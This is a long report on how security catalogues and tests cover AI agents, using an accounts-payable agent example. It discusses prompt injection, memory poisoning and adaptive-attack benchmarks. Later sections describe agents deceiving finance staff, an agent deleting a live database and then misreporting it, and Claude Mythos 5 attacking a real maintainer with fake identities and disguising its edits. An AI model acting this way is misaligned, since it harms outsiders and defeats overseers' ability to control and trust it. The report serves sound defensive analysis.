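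### Official guidance in 2026

NIST has not yet published an official list of controls for agents. Its *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) is a large general catalogue of controls, and NIST plans to publish overlays that select and adapt those controls for particular kinds of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. By the page's latest update, on 20 October 2026, NIST had released only an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI. NIST replaced "AI systems" in the project's name after an executive order in September required US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the new name doesn't mean that the overlays cover only very advanced systems.

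NIST has other work on agents in progress. Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), released on 9 November, is a draft taxonomy of attacks and countermeasures. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on agents, has a new index of attacks on them, and is open for comment until 18 December. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) is the second article in a NIST series on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission to act.

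The most direct official advice for companies that use agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it on 1 May 2026 with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK (CISA, 2026). The guidance sorts the risks into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. It then gives advice for each stage of an agent's life, starting with design.

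In its summary, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) tells organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* adds that the agencies recommend threat modelling and continued human approval of high-impact actions. By this standard, a person should release the accounts-payable agent's payments at first. The company could start by letting the agent match invoices and prepare payments, then consider letting it pay small, routine bills automatically.

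Designers also have to plan for controls failing. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, which include keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and checking that an agent is contained before restarting it. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. They cover incidents in which an agent breaks its operator's rules when no one, including an attacker, has instructed it to. The supplier fraud falls outside that definition, but the company would still need to keep evidence and be able to shut the agent down.

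### Does a catalogue encourage box-ticking?

Microsoft describes its taxonomy as "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist" and tells designers to ask whether each failure can occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether they have a control that would detect or prevent it. This advice is evidently meant to stop teams from writing "yes" beside each entry without examining their own system.

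The OpenClaw analysis supports the objection. Sandboxing is a standard recommendation, and a team could truthfully mark it as done, but in that system it left the risk of data theft at the maximum. The team would have found this only by tracing each route by which data could leave. A completed checklist can also increase the risk if managers take it as a reason to give the agent more authority.

But a team that relied only on its own diagram would rarely include attacks it had never heard of. Van hamme and colleagues admit that an attack tree is only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues the analyst consults. Someone unfamiliar with memory poisoning might not think to put a trust boundary around the agent's notes. For a small company with no security staff, even a quick read of the ten entries could reveal a serious gap, such as bank credentials that never expire.

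The case study can't show how much worse a checklist would have done, because Van hamme and colleagues did not ask a second team to assess the same system using only a checklist. The objection is strongest when a company uses a checklist as its final evidence of safety, and much weaker when a team uses one to raise questions about a diagram it has already drawn.

A reviewer can usually tell from a few rows whether the designer examined the agent or only copied the catalogue. "Memory poisoning: mitigated by input validation" could describe almost any agent. Only someone who had looked at this agent could write a row that names the supplier mailbox, the notes and the banking tool, and the reviewer can then check whether the banking tool refuses an unregistered account.

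## How does a catalogue guide testing, and what does a passed test show?

A catalogue entry describes a kind of failure, and a tester has to turn it into an experiment that shows whether the failure occurs in a particular system. To test the accounts-payable agent for memory poisoning (ASI06), a tester could send it a forged email, let it work through two sessions, and check whether any money reached the wrong account.

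### From an entry to a test

To make that test repeatable, the tester writes down:

- *The attacker's starting position*: the attacker can send email from an outside address and knows one supplier's name, but has no access to the company's systems.
- *The task*: the agent processes the March mailbox, ends the session, and pays a genuine invoice in a second session.
- *The forbidden outcome*: the ledger of a fake bank shows a payment to an account that is not in the master records.
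- *The count*: the number of runs, how many ended in the forbidden outcome, and in how many the agent paid the genuine invoice correctly.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark built along these lines. Each security case pairs an ordinary user task with an attacker's goal, and a short program then checks the simulated environment to see whether the agent carried out either one. Some benchmarks use a language model to judge the run instead, but text that fools the agent could also fool the judge. For the supplier fraud, checking the ledger also avoids relying on the agent's report that it paid "a verified supplier".

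However, a program can't check everything. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which attackers usually had to cause harm and hide it from the user. In most scenarios, a program checked the agent's actions and a model judged whether its final reply revealed the attack.

The tester also needs comparison runs without the forged email, to check that the agent still pays genuine invoices. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr describe another check in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), in which AgentDojo gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request from its user. If the agent can't pay a new account even when its user asks, then its failure to pay one under attack isn't evidence that it resists manipulation.

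A test's result can depend on how it defines a successful attack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the agent calls the attacker's chosen tool with almost exactly the chosen values. This makes models easier to compare, but a payment of £4,100 to the fraudster would count as a failed attack if the target was £4,200. The company should count any payment to an unregistered account as a successful attack.

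The attacker's goal should also look plausible. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code. A test that uses an obvious crime may therefore measure how well the model recognises crimes. Kurakin and colleagues avoided this by using mostly harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's task, while Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions that fit the agent's job. The second approach is closer to the supplier fraud, in which the payment looks like any other.

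Testers may not have to build every attack themselves. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE's partners have started writing playbooks for reproducing attacks on AI systems, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots. They plan to connect the playbooks to Caldera, MITRE's software for automating attack exercises.

### A coverage matrix for the accounts-payable agent

A coverage matrix plots the chosen entries against the places where an attacker's text or a fault can enter the system, so testers can see which combinations they haven't tried. In the matrix below, "model" marks a cell where a tester can learn something useful by giving the model a prompt and reading its response. "System" marks a cell where the test needs the whole agent, including its memory, its tools and a fake bank.

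| Entry | Supplier's email | Agent's notes | Dispute agent's messages | Banking tool's replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Model | Model | Model | Model |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | Model | Model | Model | System |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | – | – | System | System |
| ASI06 Memory Poisoning | System | Model | System | System |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | System | System | System | System |
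| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | System | System | System | – |

The dashes mark combinations that the designer has ruled out. For ASI03, the designer did so on the assumption that the surrounding program holds the bank credentials and never shows them to the model. For ASI09, the assumption is that the approval screen leaves out the bank's replies.

A test of the model alone can help with only 8 of the 21 remaining cells. In the cell for ASI06 and the supplier's email, it could show that the model would save the false account number, but not whether the number would still be in the notes a month later or whether the banking tool would refuse it. If the tool accepts only registered accounts, the model could fail its test every time without the company losing any money. Testing the ASI09 cells also requires people, preferably clerks who don't know which approval requests are part of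 the test.

### Microsoft's year of attacks on whole systems

In its year of tests, Microsoft's red team defeated human approval more consistently than any other control, and did so at "very high frequency". Indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning were both common, and the testers often combined them because one successful injection is enough to poison an agent's memory.

Microsoft describes two slower methods, contaminating a session and escalating in small steps, as highly effective and hard to detect. Detecting them requires monitoring across the whole session, which most of the systems lacked. In many of the most damaging attacks, the testers first needed details of how the agent worked, and they often got them by asking it. A tester could easily try this on the accounts-payable agent by writing to it as a supplier and asking which payments need approval.

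Microsoft's summary gives these frequencies in words and omits how many systems the team tested and how many attacks it tried. "Very high frequency" could mean half of the systems or nearly all of them. The testers may also have attacked the approval step more often because they expected it to fail. The findings can help a company decide what to test first, but it can't use them to estimate how likely its own approval step is to fail.

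The findings are stronger evidence for testing whole systems. According to Microsoft, evaluating the model alone won't reveal false claims of authority between agents, contaminated sessions, or attacks that run from an outside message to serious harm without a person approving any step. These all depend on parts outside the model. The supplier fraud, for example, appears only in a test with at least two sessions and a shared memory. Microsoft advises red teams to add all seven of its new failure modes to their coverage matrix.

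### Benchmarks and public competitions

Few companies can spend a year attacking their own agents, so many look to published results. AgentDojo is the best-known early benchmark. Two larger sets of results come from public competitions run by the security firm Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the earlier competition, held in March and April 2025.

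| Source | Scale | Models | What counts as a successful attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024 | 97 tasks, 629 security cases | 10, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The agent carries out the attacker's goal | Under 25% of cases for the best-performing agents |
| Zou and colleagues, 2025 | 44 scenarios, 1.8 million attempts | 22, from eight companies | The agent breaks its stated policy | 12.7% of user sessions |
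| Dziemian and colleagues, 2026 | 41 scenarios, 272,000 attempts | 13, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | The agent does harm, usually without revealing it | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
| Kurakin and colleagues, 2026 | 100 scenarios, up to 320 tries each | 7, including Gemini 4 Argon and Kimi K3 | The agent calls a tool unrelated to its task | 34% to 99% of scenarios, depending on the model |

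The percentages in the last column are shares of different things, so they are not comparable. In the 2025 competition, about 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or roughly 3.4%, compared with 12.7% for user sessions. A model with a low success rate per attempt can also still be vulnerable in many scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result in the later competition, with 0.5% of attempts succeeding, but attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted.

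Zou and colleagues sorted their scenarios into four categories: leaks of confidential information, harmful objectives that override the agent's rules, prohibited content, and prohibited actions. An unauthorised payment would be a prohibited action. In that category, attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 36.8% of the time, compared with 4.2% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The accounts-payable agent would face the hidden kind, because its attackers would send emails to its mailbox.

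Attacks go out of date quickly. Kurakin and colleagues write that fixed attacks like AgentDojo's had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025. By autumn 2026, they report, less than 1% of the attacks replayed from the later competition worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. To find out whether the problem was solved, they built an automated attacker from 16 AI agents that work in teams, share notes and learn from one another's failures. The most robust model they tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted the attacker in 66 of 100 scenarios. Three older Gemini models resisted in between 1 and 10, and three open-weight models in 1 each. Google's models ran without their usual extra defences, so the results apply to the models alone, not to finished products.

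The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, suggests in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that users can compare models' risks with results like these. That seems reasonable for choosing between two models, but Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as measures of real-world security. Participants spent more effort on some models than on others, and they could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take.

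Benchmarks also differ in what they evaluate. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) groups AgentDojo with benchmarks that evaluate finished runs. Other benchmarks spread an attack over several stages or poison an agent's memory for later use, and still others label individual actions as safe or unsafe. The supplier fraud is a staged attack, so a good AgentDojo score is only weak evidence that the accounts-payable agent would resist it.

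OWASP's *FinBot CTF Is Live* (2026) describes an exercise that is closer to the example. FinBot is a practice system in which several agents register vendors, look for fraud, process invoices and send messages. Participants try to make it fail, and can tamper with the tool servers that the agents rely on. Each challenge is linked to entries in OWASP's lists, MITRE ATLAS and CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses. FinBot is useful for training staff and trying out test ideas, but its results do not apply to the company's own agent.

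### The statistics of a clean result

Suppose a tester tries the supplier fraud 100 times and it never succeeds. If the tries are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

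With 100 tries, the bound is about 3%. The true rate could be much lower, even zero, but the test can't rule out 3%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%.

| Tries without a success | 95% upper bound per try | Chance that an attacker with 100 tries succeeds, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
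| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

To get the last figure below 5%, the company would need about 5,800 tries without a success. It could also limit the attacker's tries. If the system blocked a sender after three suspicious emails, an attacker with a 3% chance per try would succeed about 9% of the time. Such a limit helps less if the company bought its agent from a vendor, because the attacker might buy the same product and practise on it.

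Attempts in real tests are rarely independent. Willison quotes Anthropic's account of a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which used software versions available in July 2026. None of 720 attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against three Claude models in the coding agent Claude Code. If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4%. But if repeated attempts at one scenario usually end the same way, the evidence is closer to that from 72 independent attempts, and the bound is about 4%.

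The same dependence can make the simple formula overestimate the success of repeated attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The actual rates were lower probably because some scenarios are easy to break and others resist attack however often the attacker tries.

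An average success rate can hide this difference. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, researchers tried five malicious tasks 25 times each on an agent that used a 2024 Claude model. Repeating the attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, but the tasks differed widely in how often they succeeded and how much harm they could do. One task was to send a harmless email, and another was to steal a user's files and demand a ransom. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each task's result as well as the average. For the accounts-payable agent, a 1% success rate for redirecting payments matters more than a 50% rate for jumping the queue.

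### Attackers who adapt

The upper bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. An attacker who studies the agent and changes the attack after each failure may have a much higher chance of success. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

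CAISI saw a similar change with AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against the Claude agent. Red-teamers then developed new attacks for that model on some of the benchmark's tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time against the same agent.

The results of Kurakin and colleagues show that even a large number of failed attacks can prove little. When weaker Gemini models were used as the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted all 15,000 attempts, 150 in each of 100 scenarios. A tester who treated the scenarios as independent would conclude that at most about 3% of such scenarios could be broken within 150 attempts. But when Gemini 4 Argon itself was the attacker, 13% of the same scenarios were broken within 150 attempts, and 34% within 320. A company that tests with an older attacker model may therefore find no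 successful attacks where a newer model could find some.

Claude Code was also attacked successfully after its clean result. Security researcher Johann Rehberger tried three versions of a targeted attack, five times each, and The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports success rates of 60% to 80%.

An attack's success also depends on where it enters. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Results in one column of a coverage matrix may therefore be a poor guide to the others.

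### Covering entries without covering attacks

A tick in a coverage matrix means that someone tried at least one attack of that kind. Each catalogue entry covers many possible attacks, which may differ in wording, apparent source or the reason they give the agent for complying. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses a scheme that sorts prompt injections into six classes and 34 techniques according to how the attacker constructs the text. The usual agent benchmarks test only two to four of these classes. Because an attacker needs just one technique that works, a test that omits the most effective one makes the agent look safer than it is.

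A high success rate doesn't guarantee broad coverage either, since an automated attacker can keep repeating what worked before. Damianakis and Psounis cite a comparison in which a search that refined known attacks succeeded 45.5% of the time but found only 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that explored new attacks succeeded 40% of the time and found 81. If a company fixed only those 24, its test results would improve but most of the weaknesses would remain.

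Their own program tries every technique in the scheme, then reworks the attacks that fail. On AgentDojo, the benchmark's fixed attack succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, while their program succeeded in more than 70%. It also found at least one working attack for over 90% of the techniques. The program would still not cover the supplier fraud, because the scheme classifies hidden instructions and the forged email contains only a false statement. The tester has to add that case from the company's own threat model.

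"Passed ASI06" therefore means little without the conditions of the test. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that security claims report task performance as well as attack results, along with the versions of the model and its surrounding software, the agent's permissions, the computing budget and the exact trust boundary. A useful report on the accounts-payable agent might describe 300 two-session runs in which attackers could only send email and could rewrite each message ten times. It might then state that the attackers never caused a payment to an unregistered account and that the agent paid 291 of the 300 genuine invoices. If the vendor later replaces the model, the company knows which test to repeat.

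Testers need statistical bounds for behaviour that varies from run to run. For a rule in ordinary code, such as the banking tool's refusal to pay unregistered accounts, a programmer can instead read the code and test unusual cases, which takes far less work than sending thousands of forged emails.

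## Do the catalogues cover harm without an attacker?

An agent can do damage when nobody has attacked it. Suppose a company tells its accounts-payable agent to clear every overdue invoice by Friday, and the banking tool refuses one because the supplier's new account isn't registered. The agent falsely tells the finance department by email that it has phoned the supplier to confirm the account number, and a clerk registers the account. The agent has deceived finance staff to finish the task its owner set, and a test that sends it forged emails would not reveal this behaviour.

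The security catalogues focus mainly on attackers. OWASP describes threat modelling as analysing a system "from an adversarial perspective", and every tactic in MITRE ATLAS begins with an adversary. The parts that also cover harm without an attacker are ASI10 in the Agentic Top 10, T7 and T13 in OWASP's longer threat list, and the safety half of Microsoft's taxonomy.

### Compromised agents and misaligned agents

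An agent is misaligned if it doesn't reliably act as its developer and owner intend. Sotiropoulos defines a rogue agent (ASI10) in two ways in the same set of slides. One definition describes an agent that "becomes misaligned or compromised" and acts independently, like an employee who turns against the company. The other, on a page marked as a release candidate, covers "compromised or malicious agents" that deviate from their intended goals, collude, copy themselves or hijack workflows. The agent that lied to finance fits the first definition. It fits the second only if "malicious" can describe software that is working on its assigned task.

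Sotiropoulos lists repeated injections, behavioural drift and compromised components as causes of agents going wrong. Injections need an attacker and compromised components usually do, so drift is the main cause listed that doesn't require one. But drift suggests gradual change, and a model could take a harmful shortcut as soon as it is deployed.

From outside, a compromised agent and a misaligned one can look the same, but they need different remedies:

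| | Compromised agent | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | An attacker changed its instructions, memory or components | The model chose a harmful way to do its task |
| What an investigator may find | A malicious email or an altered tool | Only genuine inputs and the agent's own steps |
| Effect of restoring a clean copy | Removes the problem until the next attack | Little, because the clean copy uses the same model |
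| Lasting remedy | Block the attacker's route | Retrain or replace the model, or change its task and powers |
| Suitable test | Attack the agent | Give it hard tasks and chances to break the rules |

OWASP's longer list separates the two more clearly. Misaligned and deceptive behaviours (T7) covers agents that use harmful or forbidden means to reach a goal, with or without an attacker, so it fits the agent that lied to finance. T13 covers a rogue agent only when it is part of a group of agents.

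Microsoft's taxonomy sorts failures into security and safety by their effects, so misalignment can fall under either. An agent that deletes its owner's records by mistake causes a security failure, while one that harms an outsider to finish its task causes a safety failure. A designer can classify either event without knowing whether the model itself was at fault. All seven failure modes that Microsoft added in June 2026 involve an attacker.

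### The Replit database deletion

In Sotiropoulos's account of the 2025 Replit incident, the coding agent hallucinated a maintenance task, deleted the live database while carrying it out, and then gave misleading responses instead of reporting the deletion. OWASP's threat list gives a different origin for the error, but neither account mentions an attacker.

ASI10 fits if "misaligned" includes a serious error. T7 fits the misleading responses better than the deletion, which didn't help the agent reach any goal its user had set. T13 doesn't fit, because only one agent was involved. Tool misuse (ASI02) describes the deletion quite well, since the agent used a legitimate tool destructively.

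Usual countermeasures, such as keeping the agent away from the live database or requiring approval for each destructive command, could have prevented the deletion, but they don't explain the misleading responses. Sotiropoulos warns against treating deceptive behaviour as a "Terminator movie" and cites OpenAI research which found that rewarding models for supplying answers makes hallucinations worse. A model can therefore produce a false report by filling gaps with plausible text, without any plan to deceive. Whether or not the false report was planned, the owner needs a record that the model didn't write.

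### Claude Mythos 5 and the open-source project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a more troubling case in July 2026. It gave agents a cybersecurity challenge that required them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' maximum capability, they gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

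Agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations across ten runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that these 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

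T7 is the closest entry, since the agent used deception and forbidden means to complete its task. ASI10 fits less well because its definition refers to agents that deviate from their intended purpose, and UK AISI concluded that Mythos 5 was trying to solve the challenge it had been set. A monitor that only compared the agent's goal with the assigned one would have found no difference. T13 is somewhat relevant because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and reused, although AISI did not intend the agents to work as a group. Under Microsoft's definitions, the incident would be a safety failure because the people at risk were outsiders.

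The test itself partly caused this behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. But Mythos 5 also behaved this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

To examine the model's role, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident with simulated tools in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They started from a summary of the agent's work up to just before it submitted the malicious code. They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and either let the agent continue or asked it about the situation.

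With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs. The explicit ban therefore reduced attacks far more than information about the harm did. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that a summary is an unusual place for a ban. A ban in the developer's standing instructions might work better.

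The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on with the task. For example, Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the view that the maintainer was not real. They suggest that training may have rewarded this kind of reasoning, but they could not check because they had no access to the training process.

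Some of the countermeasures Sotiropoulos recommends for agents would not have helped here. Cleaning prompts and signing goals protect an agent from altered instructions, and nobody had altered the instructions in this case. Others, such as narrow limits on tools, approval of each action, and alerts when an agent contacts someone new, would probably have stopped the attack, but none of them changes the model's tendency to attack.

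### The case for a single list

Someone who favours a single list can argue that this willingness matters less than what the agent can do. An agent that can't reach the open internet can't submit code to a stranger's project, whatever makes the model try. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) similarly calls for test environments that prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

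The order of events supports this argument. AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert, before anyone knew why the agent had acted. It then tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs its tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI could resume most of its evaluations by 1 October. AISI published its study of the model's reasoning three weeks later.

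Other incidents that summer had different causes but similar remedies. Anthropic reported four in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". Willison found the AISI case's attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", given the lack of network restrictions and the disabled filters.

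Keeping one list is also more practical. A company that buys an agent usually can't retrain the model, but it can choose the agent's tools and permissions. If its staff used separate catalogues for attacks and misalignment, they might design the same banking control twice, or assume that another team was responsible for it.

### The case for separate evidence and methods

The opposing argument is that limits work only if someone chooses them well, which requires knowing what the agent might do. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access because earlier models had not used it to target people. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the company's own incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems (motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task). Better network settings would address only the operational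 security failure.

An attack test doesn't measure whether a model will misbehave without an attacker. A model could resist every forged email and still deceive a clerk to meet a deadline. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that a capability test shows what a model can do, whereas an alignment test has to establish whether it will misbehave when it has the opportunity.

Järviniemi and colleagues tried this with eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the scope of its task, and examined the reasons it gave when it stopped short:

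| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
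| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last column matters as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but mostly because it saw practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone ahead. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored zero, but the newer Claude models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Their better results could reflect better behaviour or better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra's result may make it look worse than it is, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have been more careful with real ones.

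These difficulties hardly arise when a tester sends forged emails and counts the payments. They are a good reason for specialists to develop separate methods, which have already been useful. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests AISI ran before the model's public release. A list based on past incidents could not have revealed this behaviour in a new model.

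Misalignment can also weaken the controls that a single list relies on. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of Anthropic's incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. Approval has a similar weakness if the agent is willing to deceive the approver. In the AISI case, the maintainer saw through the fake identities, but AISI says the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on people's vigilance.

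A single list is probably enough for the company with the accounts-payable agent to choose controls. A banking tool that pays only registered accounts protects against both a forger and an overeager agent, provided finance staff phone the supplier themselves. The list is much less adequate for a developer deciding whether to release a model, or for a company that gives agents open internet access. Both would need evidence about how the model behaves under pressure, and ASI10 doesn't include a method for getting it. OWASP could improve the entry by dividing it by cause, with separate tests and remedies for compromised and misaligned agents.

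### Rare and very large harms

Catalogues based on past incidents can also miss the worst possible events, because those may never have happened. Suppose one kind of failure happens 20 times a year across an industry and costs £50,000 each time, or £1 million a year. Another has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a £20 billion loss, which averages £2 million a year. Ten years of records would contain about 200 cases of the first kind and, with 99.9% probability, none of the second, so an incident count would rank the smaller risk first. Expert votes can correct for this, but only if the voters consider events outside their own experience.

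The catalogues offer some protection against very large harms. ASI10 mentions agents that collude or copy themselves, and ASI08 covers cascading failures. Sotiropoulos also recommends capping how fast agents can act and separating them from one another to limit the "blast radius" (the extent of the damage). These measures would slow a disaster as well as a minor fault.

But the entries contain no estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, and they don't list the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to deploy with ordinary controls. They are also of little help with an agent capable enough to defeat the controls.

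Developers address some of these questions in separate risk reports on individual models. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that preceded Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) sets out specific pathways to harm and weighs evidence such as usage patterns, experience with earlier models and possible sources of misalignment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the report's conclusion that the risk of significantly harmful outcomes from the model's misaligned actions is "very low, but higher than for previous models". The report provides an argument about a particular model, which a general catalogue can't, but Anthropic is judging its own product, so a buyer has reason to want an independent review.

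A company's own scoring can also hide how large a harm is. On the three-point scale used for the accounts-payable agent, any loss above £50,000 scores 3 for impact, so one misdirected payment of £60,000 gets the same score as a failure that bankrupts the company. The designer could add a separate line to the risk register for the worst loss the agent could cause before anyone stopped it, and ask the finance director to accept or reduce that amount, even if the loss seems very unlikely.

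## How complete and consistent are the catalogues?

Rare catastrophes are only one of the things a catalogue can leave out. Even a complete catalogue would be hard to use if two people filed the same incident under different entries. In 1998, John Howard and Thomas Longstaff proposed a common language for computer security incidents and listed the properties of a good classification. Researchers can check three of them with data:

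- *Mutually exclusive*: each incident fits only one category.
- *Exhaustive*: every incident fits somewhere.
- *Repeatable*: different people put the same incident in the same category.

Howard and Longstaff also wanted categories to be unambiguous, useful and widely accepted.

A top-ten list has ten entries however many risks exist, so it isn't meant to be exhaustive. The entries in the Agentic Top 10 aren't meant to be separate either, since one often leads to another. But different people do need to file the same finding under the same entry. If a tester files a finding under ASI06 and the auditor would have filed it under ASI02, the auditor may look for evidence about the wrong control.

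### Overlap in reported incidents

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 publicly reported events from 2022 to 2026 and labelled them with the entries of the Agentic Top 10. The 451 events within the list's scope received 964 labels, an average of 2.14 per event, and 350 of those events (78%) received more than one. The supplier fraud would get at least two, one for the false note and one for the payment.

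The exact average depends on the labelling method. A curator labelled many of the records by hand, and written rules then added every further entry that the evidence supported. Stricter rules would have produced fewer labels. A second label can help a designer because it may point to a second place to add a control, but it makes incidents harder to count. Kumar and colleagues warn against using their totals to rank the entries.

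Part of the overlap comes from mixing different kinds of things in one list. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, describe catalogues that put "dataset bias" (a mechanism) next to "discriminatory outcomes" (a harm) and a lack of diversity in the development team (a cause). Their taxonomy for the auditing company Eticas uses harms as entries and lists the mechanisms under each one. In such a scheme, "payment to the wrong account" could be an entry, the poisoned note would be one of its mechanisms, and the missing check against the master records would be a cause.

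Eticas also has a rule for how broad an entry should be. It splits an entry that would take two different methods to assess, and merges two entries that auditors would always test together. Under this rule, OWASP would have to split ASI10 into separate entries for compromised and misaligned agents.

The Agentic Top 10 seems to cover the field better, since all 451 records within its scope received at least one label. The 36 records outside its scope mostly involved systems that don't use a language model to generate text or plans. But some entries are so broad that a label can give a designer very little information. For example, under the registry's rule, ASI10 covers any harmful or deceptive behaviour outside an agent's intended function or authorised scope, even when an attacker is operating the agent.

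The registry also gives a rough idea of what an attack-only catalogue would miss. In 336 records, a generative AI system itself took the harmful or risky action, and 81 of these led to real harm. Of those 81, 34 (42%) involved no attacker, so they would not fit naturally in MITRE ATLAS. One team found these cases in public sources, so the true share could be very different.

### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

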